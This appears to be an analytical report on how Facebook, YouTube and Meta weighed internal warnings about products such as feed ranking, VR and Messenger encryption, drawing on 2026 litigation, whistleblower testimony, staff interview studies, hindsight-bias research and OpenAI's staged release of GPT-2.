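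Staff had just over a month to set the weights. They surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries and ran experiments in which some posts received extra likes or comments. Facebook told CNN that it had also tested three versions on some users before the launch. Jenna Burrell, a researcher at the nonprofit Data & Society, pointed out that the internal note on this work does not mention asking people about the content of posts or comments. A survey without such questions could not show whether the new weights would reward insults. The survey did find that many users placed little value on having their posts reshared, but a substantial reshare still earned 30 points.

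The known objections to Facebook's feed change all date from after its launch. In the summer of 2018, many users told Facebook in surveys that their feeds had got worse. That autumn Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of BuzzFeed, complained that the most divisive posts were spreading furthest. In November a researcher found that posts with more negative comments got more clicks, and compared Facebook's feed to fast food. By April 2019 one Polish party's social media team had estimated that the change had shifted its posts from 50 percent negative to 80 percent negative.

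Neither news report quotes an employee who predicted this before January 2018. James Barnes, who left Facebook in 2019, said the company had not understood how the change might backfire. On this evidence, the launch resembles Tay's, since nobody is known to have warned about the danger beforehand.

Some of the evidence of harm has other explanations. BuzzFeed had lost 13 percent of its traffic and had a financial interest in reversing the change, and political parties may prefer to blame an algorithm for their own negative campaigning. In Spain, insults and threats on public political pages rose 43 percent in 15 months, but that period began with the clashes over Catalan independence in late 2017. Andy Stone, a Facebook spokesman, said that a ranking change was not "the source of the world's divisions" and that some had been growing for decades. That is true, but Facebook's researchers made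 the narrower claim that the formula rewarded hostile posts.

Discounting is easier to see in Facebook's response to the proposed fixes. Part of the formula boosted posts that were likely to draw shares or comments as they passed along a chain of reshares. In tests, reducing this boost for civic and health information reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, then asked Zuckerberg to extend the change to other subjects. She told colleagues in April that he was open to testing the idea, but added, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

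This condition made a meaningful fix very difficult, because employees were objecting that MSI counted angry exchanges as a success, and a fix that worked would probably lower MSI. Zuckerberg was using the disputed measure to decide whether to correct it. He may have reasonably feared losing worthwhile conversations along with hostile ones, but he could not tell from a fall in MSI which kind he was losing.

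Facebook cut the weight of the "angry" emoji to zero in late 2020. According to a planning document, staff had asked the communications department whether 0 or 0.5 would be easier to defend publicly. The effect may have been small. In the worked example, the political attack's score would fall only from 1.88 to 1.58, even if every emoji reaction to it were angry.

In August 2021 Facebook announced that it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares for political posts. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said the company had concluded that for sensitive subjects the drawbacks of engagement measures outweighed the benefits. He also argued that people will exploit any ranking system, which is why Facebook employed a team to find and reduce the resulting problems.

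### YouTube's refused proposals

YouTube set a goal of a billion hours of viewing a day and rewrote its recommender to reach it. In 2019, Bloomberg interviewed more than 20 current and recent employees about the consequences. The Daily Herald also ran the resulting article, under the title *YouTube executives ignored warnings, letting toxic videos run rampant*. Engineers used the term "bad virality" for the popularity of offensive videos that broke no rules.

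Yonatan Zunger, the engineer who later reviewed Dragonfly, had proposed that YouTube leave such videos on the site but stop recommending them. YouTube's head of policy rejected the idea. Bloomberg says Zunger proposed this before leaving Google in 2016, but he was still there in 2017, so the date is uncertain. In January 2019 YouTube adopted much the same policy for what it called "borderline content". The proposal was therefore workable, though the article does not explain why YouTube had rejected it or what effect it would have had earlier.

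In February 2018, a video claiming that survivors of the school shooting in Parkland, Florida, were actors reached YouTube's trending page. Policy staff suggested limiting recommendations on that page to vetted news sources, but managers rejected the proposal. Bloomberg's source did not know why, but said YouTube was then trying to increase news viewing. That July, YouTube announced that it would feature established media outlets in its news sections.

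Before YouTube released YouTube Kids, an app for children, several people wanted it to offer only hand-picked videos. They lost the argument, and software chose the videos instead. The article describes what they wanted to avoid only as "content kerfuffles", so it is unclear whether they had predicted a specific harm.

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, did reject Project Bean, a plan to pay video makers according to how much engagement they attracted, even on videos without advertisements. Staff had worked on it for at least a year when Susan Wojcicki, who ran YouTube, presented it in October 2017. Two people said Pichai refused partly because it might push viewers further into one-sided content. Another said the payments would have been too complicated. The article mentions no employee who had warned about the risk of one-sided content, so although the case shows that an executive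 can stop a harmful incentive, it doesn't show that a warning led him to do so.

YouTube denied putting engagement above everything else. It said it had included a measure of "social responsibility" in its recommender since late 2016, used satisfaction surveys since 2017, and made more than 30 policy updates in 2018. It gave few details of how the responsibility measure worked, so its denial is hard to test.

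| Warning or proposal | Timing | Company's response |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook recommends extremist groups (2016) | After the tools launched, before the 2019 redesign | Said it had fixed the problem |
| Sparing Sharing (2017) | After launch | Adopted with 80% less weight |
| MSI rewards outrage (from 2018) | After launch | Partial fix in 2020; broader one refused |
| Top civic groups are full of abuse (August 2020) | After the redesign, before the election | Temporary limits, some made permanent in 2021 |
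| Hand-picked videos for YouTube Kids | Before launch | Rejected |
| No recommendations for borderline videos | After launch | Rejected, then adopted in 2019 |

### Verdicts and selected documents in 2026

Lawsuits have since made public documents that no employee leaked. A Los Angeles jury held Meta and Google responsible for injuries to a 20-year-old woman and awarded $6 million. Her lawyers had argued that the companies made their products addictive. TikTok and Snap had settled just before the trial. In March 2026, Meta also lost a case brought by New Mexico over its alleged failure to protect children from predators and was penalized $375 million, according to Claims Journal (2026).

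The Los Angeles jurors decided only the legal question put to them, which was whether two companies were responsible for one woman's injuries. They did not have to decide whether a particular manager gave too little weight to a warning.

The documents are often more useful than the verdict, but the public sees a biased selection of them. Before a trial, each side must give the other relevant records, and the plaintiff's lawyers then quote what supports their claims. Fortune (2024) described passages from New Mexico's complaint citing messages and presentations from 2020 and 2021 that showed Meta knew adult strangers could contact children on its apps. The complaint called this a "historical reluctance" to keep children safe. The messages are evidence of what Meta knew, but "reluctance" is the state's interpretation. The state would have had little reason to quote a message in which a manager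 agreed to a fix.

Companies can also withhold confidential communications with their lawyers. Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reported that the judge in a later case raised concerns about how Meta was handling this privilege. A former YouTube executive told Bloomberg that lawyers had advised employees, only verbally, not to search for troubling videos unless moderation was their job, because knowing about them could weaken YouTube's legal position. An absence of written warnings may therefore mean that nobody saw a danger or that staff had learned not to write about it. Former Meta researchers have alleged similar limits on their work.

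### Meta's settlement with the states

The largest case went to trial in Oakland, California, on 18 August 2026. Four states alleged that Meta had designed Facebook and Instagram to encourage compulsive use by children and had misled the public about the risks. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, testified that the company consistently put profit ahead of safety and focused on how often and how long people used its products. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, had begun defending its record when a settlement ended the trial on 26 August (Ortutay and Chan, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*).

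Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion over ten years to 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. Texas announced a separate settlement of more than $1 billion. About $5.3 billion of the main sum depends on YouTube and TikTok adopting similar protections and contributing money of their own. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the main changes for users under 18:

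- a two-hour daily limit and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., which only a parent can lift;
- no notifications at night or during school hours;
- hidden like counts and no cosmetic surgery filters;
- stronger age checks and the option of a feed that is not personalised.

An independent auditor will check compliance. Most of the obligations last ten years.

Only the last item on the list directly concerns ranking. Teenagers have to choose the unpersonalised feed, so Meta can keep recommending posts by default, and nothing changes for adults. Limits on time and notifications may still reduce the recommender's harm by reducing how much teenagers use it.

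Meta admitted no wrongdoing in the settlement, which does not establish that the states' allegations were true. In June, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to dismiss the claims before trial because the two sides disputed facts about deception, harmful design and what Meta knew about users under 13, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). The settlement ended the trial in its second week, before the jury could resolve those disputes. Individuals and school districts can still bring their own claims.

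Meta also had good reason to settle even if it expected to win. Calvert (2026) reports in *Unpacking Meta’s Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* that the states were seeking roughly $200 billion. A 9 percent chance of losing that much has an expected cost of $18 billion, more than the settlement. The states avoided the risk of losing and obtained design changes. Calvert notes that critics doubt a legislature could constitutionally have imposed those changes.

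### Warnings about encrypting Messenger

The New Mexico case also revealed an unusually specific pre-launch warning. It was about messaging rather than recommendations, though the two were connected. In early 2019, Zuckerberg was preparing to announce end-to-end encryption for Messenger, which would let only the recipient's device decode a message. That March, Monika Bickert, Meta's head of content policy, wrote, "We are about to do a bad thing as a company." Her message appears in a court filing described in a Reuters article carried by BusinessWorld.

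In 2018, Meta reported 18.4 million cases of child nudity and sexual exploitation imagery to the US clearing house for such reports. A briefing document from February 2019 estimated that the total would have been 6.4 million, or 65 percent lower, if Messenger had been encrypted. An update added that Meta would have been unable to volunteer information to police in 600 child exploitation cases and nine threatened school shootings.

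Antigone Davis, Meta's head of safety, explained why Messenger was more dangerous than WhatsApp, which Meta already encrypted. She wrote that Facebook's social network helped paedophiles find one another and find children, and that they could then easily move to Messenger. WhatsApp did not make it easy to meet strangers. She was therefore objecting to combining private messages with a service that introduces people to each other, not to encryption in general.

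But privacy was a serious reason to go ahead with end-to-end encryption, which stops hackers, governments and Meta itself from reading messages in transit. Dragonfly's reviewers had feared that a state could use company records to find and punish people, and encryption reduces that danger. Schneier (2026), in *New Mexico's Meta Ruling and Encryption*, highlights an argument by the technology writer Mike Masnick that holding companies liable for this kind of design choice would damage security more widely.

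The estimate also measured reports to the authorities, not abuse itself. Fewer reports would make abusers harder to catch, but the number of children harmed might change by much less than 65 percent. Because the estimate applied encryption to the previous year's activity, it could not include protections that Meta had not yet built.

Meta launched default encryption in December 2023, more than four years after the warnings. Stone said the concerns raised in 2019 were "the very reason" the company had developed new safety features, including accounts for minors that strangers could not contact first. Users could still report messages to Meta. If this account is right, the warnings made the launch safer but did not stop it. On the day of the announcement, however, an employee complained that Meta was sending fewer child exploitation reports and compared the change to laying "a big rug down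 to cover the rocks", according to the filing as quoted by IBTimes UK.

It is therefore hard to say that Meta discounted the warning when it decided to encrypt. The company heard a specific warning, had a strong competing reason, and spent years on safeguards, although nothing made public so far shows how well they worked. Bickert's other complaint is harder to answer. She wrote that Meta was making "gross misstatements of our ability to conduct safety operations" while promoting the plan, and the value of privacy would not excuse misleading people about the risks of encryption. In March 2026 the New Mexico jury found Meta liable for misleading consumers about safety (Raghavan, Ferraro and colleagues, 2026, *The Next Saga in the End-to-End Encryption Debate*), but the case covered the company's platforms generally, not just its statements about encryption.

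## What employees report in testimony, interviews and surveys

Leaked files and court records contain only what employees wrote down. In September 2025, former Meta researchers Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage told the US Senate under oath that company lawyers had controlled what they could study and how they could report it. Both had worked on the safety of Meta's virtual reality (VR) headsets, which let strangers meet as animated figures in a simulated world. With four other current and former researchers, they also gave Congress thousands of pages of documents.

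Other employees, at Facebook and elsewhere, have described warnings failing for more ordinary reasons, such as muddled priorities and tight deadlines.

### How lawyers screened Meta's research

Sattizahn and Savage traced the change to late 2021, after Frances Haugen, a former colleague, made internal Facebook research public. In *Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn*, Sattizahn (2025) described controls at every stage of a study. Researchers on sensitive subjects had to clear their plans, data and reports with an assigned lawyer. The company could rule out topics, questions or methods before a study began, or halt the work partway through. Afterwards it could soften the findings, remove them or limit who read them.

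In early 2023 Sattizahn surveyed people who used the headsets, and 44 percent reported some harm in the previous three weeks. The survey counted rudeness as harm, and 39 percent reported it, so the overall figure sounds worse than it is. But 23 percent of women and 9 percent of men said other users had made verbal sexual advances to them. Women were also about twice as likely as men to say that harm in VR had caused them anxiety or stress.

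A Meta lawyer told Jason Sattizahn to drop all questions about emotional and psychological harm. In his written answers to senators, *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn*, he recalled objecting that this would make the harm harder to prevent. He said the lawyer replied, "I know, this is ridiculous, but we have to do it." In the hearing transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Hidden Harms* (2026), he said lawyers had given the reason dozens of times: an outside audit might reveal that Meta knew.

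Savage studied children's use of the headsets, and said Meta had told her not to investigate the kinds of harm they were experiencing. She therefore had no figures to give when a senator asked how many children encountered sexual material or abuse. She estimated that every child in a social VR space would encounter something very inappropriate, because she saw it whenever she used the headset. Her estimate is much weaker evidence than a survey, but if her account is right, Meta's restrictions are the reason she had nothing better.

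The most serious allegation is that Meta had evidence destroyed. Around November 2022, when the headsets were returning to sale in Germany, Sattizahn's team interviewed a German mother and her son. The boy said his younger brother, aged about eight or nine, had received sexual propositions and requests for nude photos in VR. Sattizahn testified that Meta tried to stop the questioning and later asked the team to delete its notes and recordings.

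Meta neither confirmed nor directly disputed these events. It told the Washington Post that any such deletion would have been meant to comply with American and European privacy law, which it said requires companies to delete information collected about children under 13 without verifiable parental consent. In *Questions for the Record for Cayce Savage*, Savage replied that the mother had consented and that the team had not interviewed the younger boy or collected identifying details about him. Meta's legal position is arguable, since a recording of a boy's family might identify him even if he never speaks. But Meta could have deleted the recording and kept an anonymous note that a user had solicited a child of about eight. According to Sattizahn, the team did not discuss the incident again.

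### Warnings about three VR decisions

Much of the testimony concerns products already on sale, but the researchers also described warnings about changes that Meta had not yet made.

In mid-2022 Meta decided to let 13- to 17-year-olds use Horizon Worlds, its main social VR app, which had been for adults only. That August Sattizahn told the director of VR research that researchers feared this would harm children. The director answered that a wider audience would greatly increase use of the app. When Meta also planned to let people join from phones and computers, Sattizahn asked for research on how to stop users from hurting one another. Leaders told him they would launch without it in order to "boost user engagement".

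The second decision, known internally as Project Salsa, lowered the minimum age for the headset from 13 to 10. Sattizahn said child health and safety experts had recommended learning more about VR's effects first. According to Savage, Meta studied whether the headset suited younger children but not whether the content did, though she and other researchers had called this a serious gap. An internal presentation listed two reasons for the change: Meta expected more engagement, and it was under pressure from the Federal Trade Commission over children below the minimum age. Lowering the limit would make many of those children permitted users.

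Meta told the Post that it chose the age of 10 so it could offer suitable content, and that it consulted children and parents while creating accounts for them. Savage said lawyers never allowed her to interview anyone under 13, although she was the only VR researcher specialising in young people. Both statements could be true if other staff did the interviews, perhaps after she left in 2023.

In her third and most specific example, Savage told the senators that she had found organised groups of abusers using Roblox, a game platform popular with children, to run virtual strip clubs and pay children to strip. She advised Meta not to offer Roblox on its headsets under any circumstances, but Meta later added it to the headset's app store. She did not say who received her advice or why they rejected it, so her testimony does not show whether Meta added new protections or simply ignored her.

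### Meta's reply

Meta called the researchers' claims "nonsense" based on "selectively leaked internal documents", according to Roll Call's *Whistleblowers tell Senate panel Meta hid VR harms*. It said it had never imposed a blanket ban on research with young people and had approved nearly 180 studies related to its VR division since the start of 2022, on issues including youth safety and well-being. The company told the Post that its lawyers gave advice but never edited results, and that research leaders decided which studies to pursue.

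Both researchers agreed that Meta did safety research, and Sattizahn said that he and the other whistleblowers had carried out many of the studies themselves. They complained that lawyers had removed parts of the research, and the figure of 180 studies cannot show whether that happened. Meta could make the figure more useful by publishing the questions that researchers proposed alongside those they finally asked.

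Savage also said that Meta did not carry out every study it approved. She had proposed Project Horton, a study of how to estimate users' ages more accurately. The chief technology officer approved it with a budget of more than $1 million, but Meta cancelled it without telling her why. Meta later said that research leaders had dropped the project because the company was already developing parental controls and asking users to confirm their dates of birth. Savage answered that the controls had come out before Horton was approved, and that a child can easily enter a false date.

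At the hearing, Savage said that as far as she knew, only Mark Zuckerberg could have overruled the technology officer. She inferred this from his rank and didn't say she had seen an order from him. Meta attributes the decision to the research team's own leaders.

### Why a company may prefer not to know

A written finding can become evidence against the company that paid for it. Suppose managers suspect that a feature exposes children to abuse, and a study confirms the suspicion and suggests a remedy. If the managers decide the remedy costs too much, anyone who sues can obtain the study and use it to show that the company knew of the danger and did nothing. Without the study, the company can more easily say that it didn't know.

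Learning about a problem can also oblige a company to act immediately. American law requires a parent's consent before a company collects personal data from a child under 13, and Savage said that Meta had to remove underage accounts once it became aware of them. Meta would therefore have lost users if it had more accurate information about their ages. She and Sattizahn both believed this was why Meta did not want the information.

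The incentive not to ask is strongest when a company doesn't expect to act on what it learns. A finding helps the company's defence if it promptly fixed the problem, but helps the other side if it did nothing. Refusing to ask is an unreliable defence, since Meta still faced thousands of internal documents in the cases it lost or settled in 2026, and deliberate ignorance can look bad to a jury.

Court documents from a separate dispute support part of the researchers' account, though they concern teenagers' mental health rather than VR. In October 2025, Judge Yvonne Williams considered four sets of messages among Meta researchers, dated from November 2022 to July 2023. According to the D.C. Superior Court's *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*, some of the researchers passed on lawyers' advice to remove passages that showed Meta knew teenagers were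 developmentally vulnerable and that government investigators might use. Other messages described lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research because of lawsuits against the company.

Courts make an exception to lawyer-client confidentiality when a client uses legal advice to further a crime, fraud or similar misconduct. Judge Williams applied the exception and ordered Meta to hand over the messages. She found only probable cause, and expressly did not decide whether Meta had committed misconduct. Meta said "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*.

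In January 2026, two California courts refused to apply the exception to the same documents, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice's *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026). The federal court had sworn statements from the employees, which Williams had declined to consider. It found no evidence of destruction because the versions from before and after the lawyers' advice both still existed. In May, a federal magistrate judge again rejected the exception, this time over a slide deck that lawyers had wanted altered, but ordered Meta to produce more versions of it, according to Daily Journal's *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL* (2026). The D.C. Court of Appeals let Williams's order stand in July because it saw no "clear and indisputable error", according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Case Updates*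 (2026). That standard is hard to meet, so the decision doesn't mean the court fully agreed with her.

The California rulings are good evidence that Meta did not destroy this particular research, but they do not contradict the wider complaint that lawyers shaped it. The Los Angeles court held that lawyers' advice on how to direct future research and describe its results stays confidential unless someone destroys evidence or conceals it in litigation. Under that ruling, a lawyer can advise a company not to study a danger, and the public may never learn of the advice.

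The business groups, which supported Meta, argued that such advice is routine and often useful. An employee may write "this is negligence" in a report without knowing the term's legal meaning, or present a guess as the company's conclusion, and a lawyer should correct that. This is a reasonable defence of editing careless language, but a weak one for deleting survey questions about psychological harm, because a question makes no claim that needs correcting.

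Sattizahn told the senators that this deference to lawyers was "pure Meta". He had worked at Sony PlayStation and with former Google employees, and had not heard of it elsewhere. But his experience covers only a few companies, and the former YouTube executive who said lawyers verbally advised against searching for troubling videos was describing a similar incentive.

### Sophie Zhang's account of neglect

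Sophie Zhang, a data scientist at Facebook until September 2020, warned a UK Parliament committee in October 2021 that a law requiring companies to assess their own risks might encourage them to look for fewer problems, since "if you look for crime, you are more likely to find it" (transcript in Hendrix, 2021, *Facebook whistleblower Sophie Zhang testifies to UK Parliament*). But she blamed Facebook's failures in her own area mainly on poor organisation.

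Zhang found politicians using fake accounts to mislead their own citizens. Her reports concerned an existing product, so they were not pre-launch warnings, but they show how Facebook treated a specific, well-supported warning about misuse. In Honduras, an administrator of the president's page was openly running hundreds of fake accounts and pages. Zhang personally briefed Guy Rosen. Facebook took nine months to begin an investigation and eleven and a half months to remove the network, which returned within two weeks.

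She told the committee that everyone agreed the situation was terrible but disagreed about how much priority it deserved. She doubted that anyone was protecting the fake accounts to increase engagement, because a few thousand accounts were trivial on a service with billions of users. Political caution may have played some part, since the offender was a head of state and the people who enforced Facebook's rules also managed its relations with governments.

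On her last day, Zhang had described the same problems in a long memo to colleagues, which BuzzFeed News obtained. She attributed many of the company's actions to "slapdash and haphazard accidents" and rejected the idea that malicious people ran it. Her team's main job was to fight spam, which made up almost all fake activity. The team measured success by volume, so a small network that could influence an election counted for little. Zhang pursued such networks in her spare time.

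She also set aside her own findings of fake activity supporting politicians in Bolivia and Ecuador because she had too much other work. Bolivia later had a political crisis in which dozens of people died. She had no evidence that the fake accounts caused it, but wrote, "I have blood on my hands." Although she cared deeply about the problem, she had made the same kind of choice as the managers she criticised, because one person could not investigate every country.

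According to Zhang, a leader in her organisation told her that the political work had little impact, because a meaningful problem would have attracted press attention and led the company to do more. By that standard, an internal warning could be taken seriously only after the harm had become public, when it was too late to prevent it.

Fortune (2021) reported that Facebook did not dispute the facts of Zhang's story but "fundamentally" disagreed with her description of its priorities. Facebook told BuzzFeed News that specialist teams had removed more than 100 networks of coordinated fake accounts. Those removals are consistent with her memo, which said Facebook concentrated on the United States and Western Europe and reacted more slowly elsewhere.

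Zhang's explanation and the VR researchers' can both be right, since she left a year before Haugen's disclosures and Sattizahn and Savage say lawyers began closely controlling research after them. Sattizahn also described an older problem, much like Zhang's, that didn't involve hiding research. When he worked on Facebook Marketplace, a service for buying and selling goods, product teams refused to stop letting people message strangers with a single click because they feared any loss of engagement.

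### Studies of a wider range of staff

Whistleblowers are unusual employees, so it helps to compare their accounts with those of people who spoke to academics anonymously. Three studies published between 2021 and 2023 covered staff at many companies, though they mostly describe the industry before the race to release chatbots.

*Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (Rakova and colleagues, 2021) is based on interviews with 26 people in industry who worked on making AI fair and accountable. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali and colleagues, 2023) is based on interviews with about 25 people responsible for bringing ethical concerns into product development. *It's About Power* (Widder and colleagues, 2023) used a broader sample. The researchers surveyed 115 software engineers and interviewed 21 people across five continents, including some at non-profits, contractors and firms outside the technology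 industry. They let participants define their own concerns, which ranged from simple bugs to military uses, surveillance and whether a whole industry should exist.

Widder's team found that even relatively powerful engineers often lacked the power to resolve their concerns. Companies often respond to ethical failures with training that helps staff notice problems, but these engineers had already noticed the problems and needed influence over the decision. The researchers suggested that employees might gain more influence by acting together.

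More recent interviews, by Ahlawat and colleagues in 2024 and with product managers in 2025, point to similar limits on what staff can influence.

### What the accounts have in common

Employees complain most often about metrics. Ali and colleagues found that ethical problems were hard to quantify in companies that rewarded measurable results. Sattizahn said managers told him for years to justify safety work by its effect on engagement. He said his research for a project for religious groups during the Covid pandemic had found harassment and physical danger, and he had recommended clearer standards of behaviour and better training for the staff who detected harm. Facebook instead worked on features such as a praying-hands emoji for responding to posts. His team had to launch something that raised engagement, and some colleagues feared for their jobs if they couldn't, which gave them a reason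 to ignore even a convincing warning.

Deadlines make this worse. In Ali's study, staff struggled to get attention for ethics in companies organised around product launches. Savage said that employees who moved from Instagram to VR brought a six-month development cycle with them, and that leaders wanted entirely new parental controls in less than a year. Legal review also added months to her research. A study that starts late and takes longer may not reach the product team until after the launch.

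Many of these employees had little formal standing. Rakova and colleagues found that people often did responsible AI work on top of their official jobs, with little credit, and that companies tended to act only after outside pressure. Zhang's moonlighting and her manager's faith in the press closely match these findings. Savage and Sattizahn had official safety roles, but each was at times the only researcher covering a very broad subject. Sattizahn was responsible for safety research across all of Meta's VR software.

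An employee with little authority depends on a sympathetic manager, but sympathy is often not enough. Sattizahn's manager told him he might very well be right but that they had to follow the lawyers' instructions anyway. Ali and colleagues found that frequent reorganisations were another obstacle, because each one could separate ethics staff from the colleagues who knew and trusted them. A warning may fail because the one manager who understood it has moved to another team.

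Finally, people fear for their careers. The engineers in Widder's study said personal insecurity limited how far they could press a concern. Ali and colleagues found that raising ethical issues carried considerable personal risk, especially for people from marginalised backgrounds. Sattizahn said some colleagues who shared his worries left Meta, while others stopped speaking up for fear of losing their jobs. According to Senator Charles Grassley, Meta fired Sattizahn six months after he raised concerns about children's privacy, although an earlier review had rated him as exceeding expectations. The timing is suspicious but does not establish why Meta fired him.

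Even when employees warn managers, those who fear retaliation may describe a severe danger as a minor concern, and the managers may then reasonably treat it as one.

### How far to trust each kind of account

Sattizahn and Savage testified under oath, gave details that Meta could check, and supplied documents. But they also volunteered, were convinced that the company had behaved badly, and worked with the other whistleblowers on a joint disclosure, so the agreement among the six is weaker evidence than it would be if they had never met.

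The hearing encouraged strong statements. Several senators were promoting a child safety bill, many of their questions invited a yes or no, and nobody from Meta testified. Savage said that most of the people she met when using VR sounded younger than 13. When Senator Josh Hawley restated this as a majority of all VR users, she replied, "That's correct." Hawley's claim was much broader. People who play alone or watch films never appear in the social rooms Savage visited, and children may be especially common there.

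Interview studies avoid much of this pressure because participants are anonymous and have no case to win. But researchers recruit them through professional contacts and public appeals, which tend to attract people who already care about ethics. An engineer who raised a concern, got a quick fix and forgot about it has less reason to volunteer. A study of 20 or 30 people can show how warnings fail, but it is too small to estimate how often they do.

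Widder's survey was larger, but its 115 volunteers were not a random sample of software engineers either, and they could report only what they believed had happened. An employee who sees a product launch unchanged may conclude that nobody listened, when a manager considered the warning carefully and disagreed. An employee may also believe a warning was considered because a manager thanked them for it, when the manager never read it.

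The evidence on metrics and deadlines is the strongest, because staff at many companies described them independently, both before and after Haugen's disclosures. The evidence that lawyers discouraged research is detailed, and court documents partly support it, but nearly all of it concerns one company. Almost none of these accounts come from the executives who turned warnings down, who are best placed to say whether they misunderstood the danger, doubted the evidence or accepted the risk.

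## When it is reasonable to discount a warning

A manager who overrules a warning that later comes true can look reckless. The best defence is that the manager had to decide without knowing the outcome, and heard the correct warning alongside others that did not come true. Holding a product back also hurts the company, and sometimes the public.

### Hindsight bias

Knowing an outcome makes it seem more predictable than it was. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003, reprinted from 1975) measured this effect with short accounts of real but unfamiliar events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Some students read only the account and estimated the chance of each of four outcomes. Others also read a sentence saying which outcome had occurred, and for most of them that sentence was false. In one group of students, those who did not know the result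 gave a British victory a 34 percent chance on average, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57 percent.

In all 24 of Fischhoff's comparisons of this kind, the students thought an outcome more likely if they believed it had happened, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. The supposed outcome also changed which facts seemed important to them. Students who read of a British victory gave more weight to a remark that British officers had learned caution after some defeats. Someone who reads an old company memo after a scandal may likewise give too much weight to the one paragraph that came true.

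The students could not correct for this when Fischhoff asked them to. In a second experiment, he told them to answer as if they did not know the outcome, and their estimates were still 9.2 points too high. In a third, they had to guess the answers of other students who did not know the outcome, and their guesses were 8.7 points too high. The third task is the closest to judging a manager, because a critic also has to work out what somebody else could have known.

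FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an online record of replications, lists one successful attempt to repeat the study, with 890 participants, and two failures. One of the failures, *Hindsight Bias* (Seda and colleagues, 2025), repeated the second experiment with 431 people in Brazil and found only a small effect, even after combining all the comparisons. The other failure's result is worded almost identically, so the two may describe the same data. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), a review of the work that followed Fischhoff's paper, reports that researchers have found the bias in a wide variety of settings and that warning people about it has no discernible effect. The bias is probably real, but its size seems to vary.

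An experiment on legal liability is closer to a launch decision. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, asked 76 Stanford students about a city that could pay $100,000 a year for a winter drawbridge operator. The operator could prevent a flood that would cause $1 million of damage, so hiring one was worthwhile if the yearly chance of such a flood was above 10 percent. Of the students who considered this as a planning question, 24 percent wanted to hire the operator. The others heard nearly identical evidence as jurors after a flood, and 57 percent held the city responsible for not hiring one. A judge's reminder about hindsight made no difference.

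This result strongly supports the managers, since a majority condemned a choice that most people would have made beforehand. But Kamin and Rachlinski acknowledge that the planners could have been wrong instead, because people may underestimate dangers that have not yet occurred. An outcome can also be evidence of how large the risk was beforehand. *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the *Columbia Law Review*, says courts have failed to consider this possibility systematically. One violent broadcast would have been weak evidence of how dangerous Facebook Live was at its launch, but about two a month suggests that the danger was substantial from the start. That rate does not prove that managers could have known this.

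### Signals and noise at Pearl Harbor

Fischhoff's work owed much to Roberta Wohlstetter, a military analyst whose 1962 book *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* examined why the Japanese attack in December 1941 surprised the United States. RAND's *Roberta Wohlstetter* (2019) sums up her explanation as a failure to see the signals amid the noise. Wohlstetter wrote that a signal is "always crystal clear" after the event but "obscure and pregnant with conflicting meanings" before it.

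Senior managers at a technology company have a similar problem. Google sometimes had 70 launches in a week, and even one warning about each would leave managers with 70 to assess. Some would concern trivial faults, others would contradict one another, and managers could not rely on an employee's confidence to tell which were right. A reporter who later investigates one failed launch reads the warning about it without reading the other 69.

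The comparison with Pearl Harbor only partly excuses managers who discount warnings. Some warnings are easy to pick out, such as the memo on Twitter Blue, which safety staff presented directly to the people in charge. Wohlstetter also concluded that since nothing can provide certainty, "our plans must work without it". The economist Thomas Schelling's foreword to her book, quoted in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018), lists several causes of surprise, including people's inability to respond to a crisis until they are sure it is one, "which is usually too late".

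Waiting for better evidence therefore has its own risks. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* models the choice between alerting a leader immediately and waiting to learn more while the situation changes. A product team that waits a week before launch may find out whether testers' doubts are justified. If it launches first and then waits for evidence, it may find out only when people are hurt.

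### The missing denominator

The public can't calculate what share of internal warnings turn out to be right. It knows about some of the correct ones but not how many staff gave in total, because a company has little reason to publish a warning about a product that then caused no trouble.

News coverage makes employees who give warnings look more accurate than they are, because reporters usually start with a harm and search for someone who predicted it. In a company with thousands of employees, they will often find someone. An employee who objected to every launch would eventually be right about one, and the resulting article might not mention the other objections.

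OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) said the company was exploring ways to share statistics on safety incidents. Such figures would be useful, but they would count harms, not warnings. Outsiders would also need to know about the launches that went well despite staff objections.

Even a complete list of warnings would be hard to score. If engineers fix a fault because of a warning, no harm follows, and the warning can look like a false alarm. A warning can also be sound without coming true. If a reviewer correctly gives each of ten products a 20 percent chance of causing serious harm, about eight should cause no serious harm.

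### OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2

The best-known possible false alarm in AI is the warning about GPT-2, which OpenAI heeded. In February 2019 the company announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several coherent paragraphs. OpenAI had built four versions but released only the smallest, fearing that people would use the others to generate fake news, impersonate someone by email or automate abuse on social media. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how the company then released two larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November, nine months after the announcement.

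During those months, OpenAI watched websites and forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate movements. It found people discussing misuse, but few had explicit plans and those involved showed little technical knowledge. OpenAI believed press coverage of its announcement had prompted the discussion, which had declined by mid-May. When it released the full model, OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". In a survey by Cornell University, people gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, only slightly above the 6.72 for the version already available.

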